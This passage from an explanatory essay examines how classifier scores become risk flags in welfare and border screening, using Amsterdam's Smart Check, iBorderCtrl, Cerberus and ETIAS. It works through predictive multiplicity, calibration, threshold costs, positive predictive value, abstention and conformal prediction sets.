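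Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

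Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", not whether it was fraudulent. The label was modest in that it didn't accuse anyone, but it was an opinion about what officials should do next, and it is hard to say what would prove such an opinion false. The labels came from 3,400 earlier investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was "prone to subjective interpretation". More than half the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

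The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

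To correct the model, the data scientists changed the weight of each training case. Among investigation-worthy applications, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among the other applications. This weakened the association between the label and features correlated with a non-Western nationality. When they tested the new model, the difference between the two groups had almost disappeared.

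In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was about as likely as they were to pick an application that deserved investigation. This last comparison uses the caseworkers' earlier record, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot.

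Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among new applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It is less clear why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may be chance, because dividing 1,600 applications by sex and nationality leaves small groups. Some may also come from how the label was defined. A flag counted as "wrong" if an investigator disagreed with it, so if investigators in 2023 had different standards for what was worth investigating, the error rates could have changed even if the model treated everyone as before.

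Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The experiment had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The project team had hoped for another year of testing. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, had wanted the city to stop in 2022, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

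Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. He has a point, although a caseworker can at least be asked why she flagged a file. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. The version last changed in September 2025 still described the model as better than a staff member at assessing which applications to investigate.

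### Equally accurate models with different answers

Rotterdam retrained its model every year and changed its selection of variables four times, so a recipient's score could change even if nothing in her life had changed. Changing the random numbers that start the training can also produce a different model, even with the same data and variables. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) gave the name "predictive multiplicity" to cases where models that perform almost equally well give the same person different labels. They built on the work of the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 named the discovery that many different models can fit the same data after *Rashomon*, a film whose witnesses contradict one another.

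Their paper gives a small example, adapted here to visitors. Suppose 100 past visitors each answered two yes-or-no questions, with 25 people for every combination of answers. Those who gave exactly one "yes" overstayed, and everyone else left on time. A linear classifier, which adds up points for the answers and flags any total above a threshold, can label at most 75 of them correctly. There are four ways to reach 75, each mislabelling a different group of 25. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 people, and for every visitor, one of the four disagrees with the other three.

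Marx and his co-authors measure such disagreement by starting with a baseline model *h*₀, the one the agency would install. Its competitors are all the models *h* whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a chosen tolerance, often one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if the agency replaced the baseline with a single competitor:

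ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *n* is the number of people, *x*ᵢ is the data about person *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the two models disagree about that person and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label is changed by at least one competitor, while discrepancy is the largest share whose labels are changed by a single competitor. In the example with 100 visitors, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance.

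Both measures describe a whole population, and the traveller would rather know about herself. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, offer a measure for one person. They resample the training data many times, train a model on each version, and ask how likely it is that two of the models, picked at random, would agree about her. They call this self-consistency. If *B* models vote, *B*₁ to flag her and *B*₀ to clear her, then

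SC = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Suppose the border agency trains ten models, of which six flag the traveller and four clear her. Her self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 4 × 6)/(10 × 9), or about 0.47. This is the share of model pairs that agree about her, since 15 of the 45 possible pairs agree to flag her and 6 agree to clear her. Two of the agency's models are therefore about as likely to disagree about her as to agree. Self-consistency would be 1 if all ten models agreed and 0.44 if they split five-five, which is the lowest possible value for ten models. With a very large number of models divided six to four, it would be 0.52.

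High self-consistency means only that the training process keeps producing the same label. The label could still be wrong, because any error in the exit records would affect all ten models.

### How often models disagree

The early measurements came mostly from American criminal records. Marx and colleagues used eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, and counted a model as a competitor if it was at most one percentage point less accurate than the best linear model. Depending on the dataset, at least one competitor would change the label of between 4% and 53% of people. On one dataset drawn from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. On another, which concerned violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

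These models were wrong about roughly a third of cases, so they could differ widely in which cases they got wrong. The measured ambiguity also depends on how competing models are found. On the first COMPAS dataset, it was 44% when the researchers searched for every possible competitor, but 10% when they compared 1,100 models made with ordinary software. A quick check can therefore reveal disagreement, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

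Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, another kind of model, on COMPAS data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5, the lowest possible value. On a dataset about income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended ambiguity and discrepancy from labels to scores. It counts a person as affected if a competing model would change her score by more than a set amount, so she can be affected even when every model flags her.

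Larger modern networks have not removed the problem. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on medical images, 50 for each combination of image type and network design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and almost none differed in accuracy by a statistically detectable amount. Yet the share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because a different prediction from just one model is enough to count an image as unstable.

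In the same study, larger networks produced more stable labels when they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, a network with nearly four times as many parameters raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of stable images rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement hardly changed, but about 5% of the images moved from stable to unstable or the reverse. An agency that upgrades its model may therefore change which people get an unreliable label without changing the model's average performance.

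Work from 2026 focuses on individual cases. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union retrain their models, measure how much the resulting models disagree about each person, and pass this information to the organisations that use the system. In their view, models that contradict one another about a person arguably cannot make a reliable prediction about her, however accurate they are overall. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) adds a test that makes many slight changes to a person's data and counts how often competing models depart from the original label. A traveller's flag would do badly on this test if it disappeared when her age changed by a year.

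All these rates come from criminal records, household finances and medical images. They make it likely that border and benefits models disagree too, but they don't measure how much. Rotterdam's young welfare recipients would be a good group to test, since the model was trained on only 52 of them, and its predictions for others might well have changed if it had been trained on a different 52.

### Whether such a label is arbitrary

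Suppose the agency installed one of the six models that flag the traveller. The four that clear her are just as accurate, so the agency can't justify its choice by accuracy. It may have installed that model because of a random starting number, or because an engineer trained it first. The decision to refuse her would then depend on something that has nothing to do with her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability". *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the phrase to a borrower whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept.

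*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) formalises this complaint as a theorem. Unless the decision maker has good reason to think its chosen model is better, the amount of disagreement between models sets a minimum for the probability that a decision is open to challenge. An agency might invoke this exception by choosing the competing model that treats groups most equally. That is a better reason than a random number, but it may not leave only one model. When Marx and colleagues tried this approach on COMPAS data, 102 competing models were still within one percentage point of the best on fairness as well.

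The natural reply is that any consistent rule has to draw a line somewhere. A country that lets people vote at 18 could have chosen 17 or 19, and it does no wrong to someone who turns 18 the day after the election. The agency treats everyone alike by using one model and one threshold, while Amsterdam could not claim the same of its caseworkers. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the research, describes arbitrariness as an unavoidable by-product of learning from data. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. They worry more about one system making the same arbitrary decision everywhere, in which case the traveller would be refused at every airport instead of one.

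This reply defends the threshold well but not the model. Moving the voting age affects only people close to it, and they know who they are. Changing the model reorders people. A traveller who scores 0.30 on one model and 0.94 on another isn't a borderline case, and she can't look up the scale on which the agency measured her. A points-based visa also uses one scale where others would have been defensible, but the government publishes the points, and someone can be asked to defend them.

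How much uncertain labels and disagreements between models matter depends on what happens after a model flags a traveller. If an officer only asks her another question, the choice of model may make little difference to whether she gets in. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, observes that the literature generally doesn't test whether disagreements between models affect the decisions people make using those models.

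Chance can be acceptable in official decisions. Rotterdam chose some welfare recipients for investigation at random, and being chosen that way implied nothing about them. When equally accurate models split six to four on whether to flag someone, a flag is also partly the result of chance, but the officer reads it as "high risk". The agency could identify such flags by retraining the model and comparing the results. Frohnapfel and colleagues think this may be feasible even during an audit.

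## How a score becomes a flag

The invented border agency flags every visitor who scores above 0.60. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the agency chose 0.60 and whether about 62 in 100 visitors who score 0.62 actually overstay.

### Whether 0.62 means 62 in 100

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of what they predict. With *S* for a visitor's score and *Y* = 1 for an overstay, the condition is

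P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*, for every score *s*

Few visitors have exactly the same score, so engineers usually sort past visitors into groups with similar scores. In each group *i* they compare the average score, *s*ᵢ, with the share of people who overstayed, *o*ᵢ. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) |*o*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

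Here *n*ᵢ is the number of people in the group and *n* is the total. Suppose the agency tests its scores on 1,000 past visitors. In the first group, 700 people have an average score of 0.10, and 10% of them overstayed. The next 200 average 0.40, and 30% overstayed. The last 100 average 0.70, and half overstayed. The gaps are 0, 0.10 and 0.20, which gives an error of 0.04. The error is small because most visitors have low scores, far below the threshold, but among the people the agency flags, the scores are on average 0.20 too high.

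Selective labels can make this test impossible for the scores that matter most. If officers turn away everyone with a flag, the agency can check only the scores below 0.60. It could check higher scores by admitting a few flagged visitors at random, though that might be hard to explain to a minister.

Scores can also be right on average but wrong for people unlike most of those in the training data. Suppose 1,000 visitors score 0.62. Common routes were taken by 900 of them, of whom 585 overstay. The other 100 took the traveller's unusual route, and 35 of them overstay. In total, 620 of the 1,000 overstay, so the score is calibrated, yet for visitors on her route it should be 0.35. The agency could find the error by checking each route separately, but not if it has files on only eight earlier visitors who took hers.

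A difference between the training data and the people screened can distort every score. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were "investigation-worthy", against the 7% of applications that caseworkers normally flagged. Suppose a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, was right for a pool in which exactly half the cases deserved investigation. To adjust it for a pool in which 7% do, one turns the score into odds and multiplies them by the odds in the new pool:

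(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

These odds mean that an application at the threshold had about a 9% chance of deserving the investigation it triggered. This assumes that the caseworkers' 7% was about right, that applications that deserve investigation look the same in both pools, and that the city had not already adjusted its scores.

### The costs behind a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to weigh the two possible errors against each other. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging someone who would have left on time and c_FN the cost of missing someone who overstays, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency flags a visitor with a calibrated score *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. If it lets her through, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Flagging her is cheaper when

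(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN

which is the same as

*p* > *t*, where *t* = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of losses from the threshold. A threshold of 0.60 implies that c_FP/c_FN = 0.60/0.40, so the agency treats a false flag as 1.5 times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there has said so. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 unit, flagging the traveller at 0.62 has an expected loss of 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.57, only slightly less than the 0.62 for clearing her. If the agency decided that a false flag was twice as bad as a miss, the threshold would rise to 2/3 and the program would clear her, even though she, her data and the model had not changed.

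Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and the agency doesn't bear all of the harm. A false flag may take 15 minutes of an officer's time, while the traveller may lose her trip. An agency that counts only its own losses will set a lower threshold than one that also counts the traveller's. If an agency looking for terrorists considers a miss 9,999 times as bad as a false flag, as it might, it will flag anyone whose estimated probability of being a terrorist is at least 1 in 10,000. The program could then be working as designed when an officer reads "high risk" next to the name of someone who is almost certainly harmless.

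The right threshold also depends on what the flag leads to. A one-in-ten chance of overstaying might justify another question, but hardly a refusal. The invented agency chose 0.60 partly with questioning in mind, but its officer then wrote "high risk, refused". The agency could have used two thresholds, one for questioning and one for refusal, with different words on the screen for each.

### Flags by quota

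Some agencies set the threshold by how many cases their staff can handle. Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by score and referred the top tenth. Suppose the border agency has enough officers to question 50 visitors a day. If 1,000 people arrive, it flags the top 5%, and if 5,000 arrive, the top 1%. The traveller's score of 0.62 might get her flagged on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

A flag of this sort means only that someone had one of the day's highest scores. Fifty people would get it even on a day when every visitor intended to go home. A quota does keep officers from receiving more cases than they can handle, and because only the order of the scores matters, an error that makes every score 20 points too high doesn't change who is flagged. The problem is that the people flagged are labelled "high risk" when possibly none of them are, so "selected for a check" would be a more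 accurate label.

### The lie detector iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector that gave border agents a risk number, has published test results detailed enough to show what its flags would mean. The project received €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme and planned pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. It aimed to speed up border checks. Travellers whom the system judged likely to have lied would go to a human guard for another interview. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, examined the project's public documents and worked out how the lie detector would perform on real travellers.

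The developers recruited 32 people and assigned 17 to be deceivers and 15 to be truth-tellers. The deceivers received invented identities and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder in a clear packet that stood for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" Software cut the video into one-second segments and described each with 38 features, including blinks of the left eye, reddening of the face and the person's gender. This produced 86,586 examples, each labelled as truth or deception.

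A neural network scored every segment, and the system averaged these scores to rate each answer. Before averaging, it could discard segments in which the expression fitted neither category. An answer could therefore get a confident rating from a few clear seconds, and the rating would not show that other seconds had been unclear. Allowing the system to abstain, or give no rating, would have kept that doubt visible.

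To test the network, the developers held back one deceiver and one truth-teller, trained it on the other 30 people, and checked how often it was right about the two it had not seen. They did this nine times. On average it was right 73.7% of the time about deceivers and 75.6% of the time about truth-tellers, and these averages became the reported accuracy. The results varied widely between rounds. In one, the network was right 100% of the time about the truth-teller and 10% of the time about the deceiver. In another, the figures were 38% and 100%.

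Nine people in each role are too few to estimate an average precisely when the results vary this much. If the nine truth-tellers were a random sample of honest travellers, a rough 95% interval for the true average would run from 57% to 94%, so the system might wrongly flag anywhere from 6% to 43% of honest travellers. For deceivers the interval is wider, from 47% to 100%.

When the developers let the same people appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95% and barely varied between rounds. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reject this second test as a validation, since the system will assess people at a border who weren't in its training data. They suspect overfitting, although they couldn't confirm it without the data. The 86,586 examples came from only 32 people, and segments of the same face resemble one another, so the network had probably learned much more about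 those individuals than about lying.

The ground truth is doubtful too, because the deceivers were acting and had nothing at stake. Reviews of earlier research also find that judging lies from non-verbal behaviour is only slightly better than guessing. One reason may be that honest people also try to seem honest when an interview matters. The camera's low frame rate is another problem, since the system was supposed to pick up micro-expressions, which can last as little as a twenty-fifth of a second. Researchers typically film them at 200 frames per second, but iBorderCtrl used 30, so the shortest would occupy about one frame.

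### The share of flagged travellers who lied

Suppose the reported averages are correct all the same. The system flags 73.66% of liars and 24.45% of truthful travellers. An officer with a flagged traveller in front of her needs a different figure, the share of flagged people who lied, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate *b*, the share of all travellers who lie, and Bayes' rule gives

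PPV = 0.7366*b* / (0.7366*b* + 0.2445(1 − *b*))

If 5% of travellers lie, there are 50 liars among 1,000. The system flags about 37 of them and misses 13. It also flags 232 of the 950 people who told the truth. Only 37 of the 269 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 13.7%, or about one in seven. An officer who has heard that the system is about 75% accurate might easily think that a flagged person has a 75% chance of lying.

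The flag does carry some information. It makes lying about three times as likely in terms of odds, because 73.66% is three times 24.45%. But tripling a very small number still leaves a small number, as the results for 10,000 travellers show:

| Travellers who lie | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1,842 | 1,834 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 368 | 2,323 | 13.7% |
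| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 2,443 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 or 1 | 2,445 | 0.03% |

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found no clear estimate in the project's documents of how many travellers lie, so nobody can say which row would apply. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, the system would have to cut the share of honest travellers it flags from 24% to about 0.07%, while still catching as many liars, for half its flags to be right.

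The table also shows why a test that is useless for screening everyone can still be of some use on a few people. If officers tested only travellers they already had good reason to suspect, and one in four of those travellers was lying, a flag would be right half the time. The US National Research Council similarly concluded in 2003 that even if the polygraph worked as well as its vendors claimed, it would produce too many false positives to screen people among whom wrongdoing is rare.

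iBorderCtrl ended in 2019 as a research project. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who became a member of the European Parliament a few months later, sued the EU agency that had managed its funding in March of that year to obtain documents about it, including ethical and legal assessments. The EU's General Court granted him partial access in 2021 but let the agency withhold other material to protect the participants' commercial interests, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal in 2023.

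### Colours, rules and unusual travellers

The UK Home Office is developing a much larger system, Cerberus, with the defence company BAE Systems. It analyses data on passengers and freight to choose whom and what to check. Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche interviewed six of the senior officials and engineers behind it in 2022 and 2023 for *The Legal Infrastructures of UK Border Control*. The designers described an output in three colours. Red means a threat, green means the person can go through, and amber means the person has done something abnormal but not illegal.

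A targeting team reviews these leads, discards some, and sends the rest to officers at the border. According to one designer, the frontline teams then have 15 seconds to decide. They don't need to know "the chemistry of the machine", the designer said, because "they can just trust it". This is how the designers imagined the work, and officers may behave differently. But a system designed for 15-second decisions leaves little time to explain doubts.

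Amber groups people by how unusual their behaviour is, not by how unsure the system is that they are red, so using three colours doesn't necessarily preserve more uncertainty than a single flag. One interviewee described a passenger who nearly always flies to Majorca and then books a flight to Saudi Arabia. The interviewees hoped for a larger share of ambers, since the reds should already be on a watch list. An officer who sees amber can't tell from the colour whether it reflects real evidence or a change of holiday plans.

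At the time of the interviews, Cerberus used rules rather than machine learning. Analysts asked experienced officers what risk looks like and wrote the answers into the system. Next, machine learning would adjust the weight of each rule and switch off unproductive ones. Later, it might propose its own patterns. Staff would examine these before use, since they might include something like "people on a Wednesday travel with cheese". Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche note that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems for assessing EU passenger records.

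A traveller who learns of a fixed rule can dispute its conditions, as the applicant in Amoore's credit example can. But fixed rules also produce false positives, and Bayes' theorem applies to them in the same way. One official described a case in which a dog barked at a passenger's bag and officers found a large amount of cash. Analysts could then write a rule for similar bookings, perhaps those on the same route through the same travel agent. They could also search old bookings and put the names they found on a watch list. The share of those people who carried cash depends on how many others book that way for ordinary reasons, which analysts can't learn from a single discovery.

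Officers' feedback should help to remove bad rules. Officers record whether each target was "good or not", so a rule that keeps flagging innocent people will eventually have a poor record. But the feedback covers only people whom officers stopped, so it can't show whom the rules missed. The Home Office's *Cerberus Programme Accounting Officer Assessment 25 Oct 2024* (2024) argues that combining the data in one system will help identify threats better and increase detections and seizures. Those aims are reasonable, but a count of seizures doesn't include the people stopped for nothing.

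Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly* examined four private companies that sell similar software to governments. Executives at one of them, the Swiss start-up Travizory, said their system flags people who resemble known offenders or whose behaviour is unusual. The company's chief data scientist called the algorithms "black boxes" and the way they reach a decision "kind of a mystery". The data can also be wrong. A Dutch activist obtained his own passenger records, which included flights he had never taken and omitted others he had taken.

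A flag that marks someone as "unusual" can't be checked against an outcome. A prediction that a traveller will overstay can be checked later if she is allowed to enter. But a passenger with a rare pattern of travel is unusual by definition, even if she is innocent, and a system that flags the most unusual 1% of passengers will flag that share whatever they have done. Such a flag has a meaningful positive predictive value only once someone specifies a further category, such as traffickers, and counts how many flagged people belong to it.

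Some vendors have promised systems that change their own rules. Privacy International's *Pre-crime software for border guards*, which draws on a 2018 article, describes LineSight, a product of the American company Unisys. Unisys claimed that the software began assessing risk when a traveller first intended to travel, updated the assessment at every stage up to arrival, and could generate new rules from experience. Critics objected that officers should need probable cause for an intrusive search. Changing rules also make the figures in this section hard to establish, because a test of the old rules may not apply to flags raised under the new ones.

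The EU's own system, ETIAS, will require visitors who don't need a visa to apply for permission before they travel. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, software will check each application against databases and a watch list, and then against screening rules. The rules use an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The risks they screen for are based partly on statistics about groups of travellers with unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal. A rule based on refusals may repeat earlier officials' suspicions.

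ETIAS rules are fixed once officials have set them, although Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche mention plans to use machine learning in creating them. If an application matches a rule, an official in one of the participating countries must assess it individually. The match can't lead automatically to a refusal.

None of this has started yet. The European Commission (2025) announced that ministers had set the launch for the last quarter of 2026. But eu-LISA, the agency responsible for the system, conceded that this was no longer feasible after technical faults and delays in the EU's biometric entry/exit system. Klurman (2026) reported the concession in July in *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again*, citing the Financial Times. By August the postponement was indefinite, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland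 (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch in 2026 unlikely.

### What a closer look costs

Agencies can reply that a flag only directs an officer's attention and doesn't decide the outcome. In that case a low positive predictive value may be acceptable, as it is in medicine, where doctors follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. If 5% of travellers lie and guards interview the 269 people iBorderCtrl flags, 37 of them would be liars, compared with about 13 if guards picked 269 travellers at random. So even a flag that is usually wrong could help guards use their time, provided the reported accuracy held up outside the laboratory.

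Whether a second interview is worthwhile depends on how rare liars are and how long the interview takes. If it lasts 15 minutes and 5% of travellers lie, truthful travellers would together spend about an hour and a half in interviews for every liar flagged. If only one in 1,000 lies, they would spend about 83 hours. Even then, the guard may not recognise the liar in the interview.

These harms may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If errors were independent, a truthful woman who crossed the border ten times would have a 94% chance of being flagged at least once. But the errors may well not be independent. If the network reacts to something about her face, it could flag her at every crossing and never flag the truthful man behind her.

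For ETIAS, officials will take the closer look on paper before the journey. The Commission expects to process most applications within minutes, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, but an application may take up to 14 days if officials need more information and 30 days if they want an interview. A delay probably won't disrupt the plans of someone who applied a month ahead, but it could make someone miss a funeral, even if the official eventually decides that the rule picked out the wrong person.

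A closer look can also require more than time from the person flagged. To get one, Weizman would have had to name people who had trusted his agency, and they would have shared the harm from his flag. This is another reason c_FP is hard to estimate from a flagging agency's own accounts.

The defence is weakest when the flag takes effect before a traveller reaches the border. SITA, another of the companies in the Lighthouse Reports investigation, hopes to help governments "export" their borders to every place where passengers board a flight, ship or train. Experts warned the reporters that profiling could undermine the right to seek asylum. If a flag keeps a refugee off the plane, she may never get to make her claim to an officer.

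## Methods that keep uncertainty in the output

The border agency's threshold of 0.60 gives every traveller one of two results, even when the classifier has little information. Engineers can also build classifiers that can give no label, give several, or show how much their models' predictions differ. The oldest option, giving no label, dates from 1957, when the engineer C. K. Chow began to work out which cases a program should leave unlabelled.

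### Giving no label

A classifier that withholds its answer abstains, and a person decides the case instead. Chow's rule compares the cost of abstaining with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and abstaining costs *d*. If the more probable label has probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The program should therefore abstain when

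1 − *p* ≥ *d*, which is the same as *p* ≤ 1 − *d*

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form. If the agency considers an abstention 30% as bad as a wrong label, *d* is 0.3, and the program gives a label only when that label's probability is above 0.70. Calling the traveller at 0.62 "high risk" has an expected loss of 0.38, which is more than 0.30, so she gets no label. The visitor at 0.99 still gets a flag. With two categories, the program abstains on every score from 0.30 to 0.70, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. The visitor at 0.58, whom the old threshold cleared, therefore gets no label either.

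This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the agency's threshold of 0.60 implied that a false flag was 1.5 times as bad as a miss. With that weighting, the penalty for abstaining on the traveller is still only about half the expected penalty for flagging or clearing her. The program would now abstain on scores from 0.30 to 0.80, because flagging requires stronger evidence when a false flag is worse. According to *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* (2025), abstaining stops being an option when its penalty reaches half the harmonic mean of the penalties for the two errors, which is 0.6 for the agency.

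Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. Small errors often don't matter, since a visitor who scores 0.88 but should score 0.96 gets a flag either way. Poor calibration is a bigger problem. If a classifier gives 0.75 to a group in which only 55% overstay, Chow's rule will flag them all.

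Chow's rule also misses an important sort of doubt, which arises when a case resembles nothing in the training data. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, calls withholding a decision for this reason outlier abstention, and distinguishes it from ambiguity abstention, where a case fits both categories about equally well. The rule uses only the score, so it handles only ambiguity. A visitor who arrives by a route the agency has never seen might score 0.95, and the rule would flag him rather than abstain.

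### Giving every label the data can't rule out

Another option is a prediction set, a list of all the labels that remain plausible. Split conformal prediction produces such sets from any trained classifier. The procedure that Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe would work like this at the border agency:

1. The agency sets aside 99 past visitors whose outcomes it knows and whose files it didn't use for training.
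2. For each of them it calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. If the classifier gave "risky" a probability of 0.9 and the visitor did overstay, the score is 0.1. If the visitor left on time, it is 0.9.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *n* is the number of visitors, *α* is the error rate it will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 visitors and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest.
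4. For a new visitor, it works out the score each label would have and keeps every label whose score is no higher than the 90th.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For the traveller at 0.62, "risky" has a score of 0.38 and "not risky" has a score of 0.62. Both are below 0.70, so her set contains both labels. For a visitor at 0.80, the scores are 0.20 and 0.80, so his set contains only "risky".

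The method works because, if a new visitor comes from the same population as the 99, the score of her true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A bad classifier also meets this guarantee, but by giving both labels to almost everyone.

Here, anyone who scores between 0.30 and 0.70 gets both labels. Chow's rule abstained in the same range at *d* = 0.3, but the match is a coincidence. Chow's limits depend on the penalty for abstaining, while these depend on the accepted error rate and on how the classifier performed on 99 people.

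The sets can be hard to interpret. If a better classifier brought the 90th score down to 0.35, a label would need a probability of at least 0.65 to stay in the set. The traveller's set would then be empty, and an officer might take a blank screen for an all-clear. An agency can avoid this by using a different nonconformity score that always keeps the most probable label. With only two categories, a set containing both, "risky or not risky", is true of everybody, so it amounts to an abstention. Sets are more informative when there are more labels. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the example of a set containing a felony arrest and a misdemeanour arrest, both of which may lead an official to the same decision.

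### What the 90% covers

The guarantee holds on average across all visitors. If 900 of 1,000 visitors take common routes and their sets contain the true label 95% of the time, the sets for the other 100 could contain it only 45% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual without strong assumptions about the data.

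An agency can get a guarantee for each group by running the procedure separately on each, a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction. This requires enough people in every group. The traveller's route has only eight earlier visitors, and even if all eight were available for step 3, the formula would require the ninth smallest of eight scores. By convention that score is infinite, so everyone on the route gets both labels, which accurately reflects how little the agency knows about them.

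The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the people who receive a single label either, and an officer could easily overlook this. Suppose 600 of 1,000 visitors receive both labels. Those 600 results can't be wrong because they include both possible outcomes, so all 100 permitted errors could fall on the other 400 visitors, in which case a quarter of the single labels would be false. If overstaying is rare, the label "risky" could be wrong much more often than that.

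A change in the population removes the guarantee. If war breaks out in the traveller's country, her score can no longer be ranked with scores from peacetime. Selective labels cause the same problem from the start, because the 99 visitors were all people the agency admitted. The "true label" in step 2 is also only the recorded label, so if clerks keep careless records, the set may reliably contain the label a clerk would have recorded rather than the correct one.

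### Showing that models disagree

A prediction set doesn't show an officer whether a case is uncertain because the agency has too little data or because the outcome would be uncertain even with more. An ensemble, a group of models trained in different ways, can show the difference if the officer sees the spread of the models' scores and not just an average such as 0.62.

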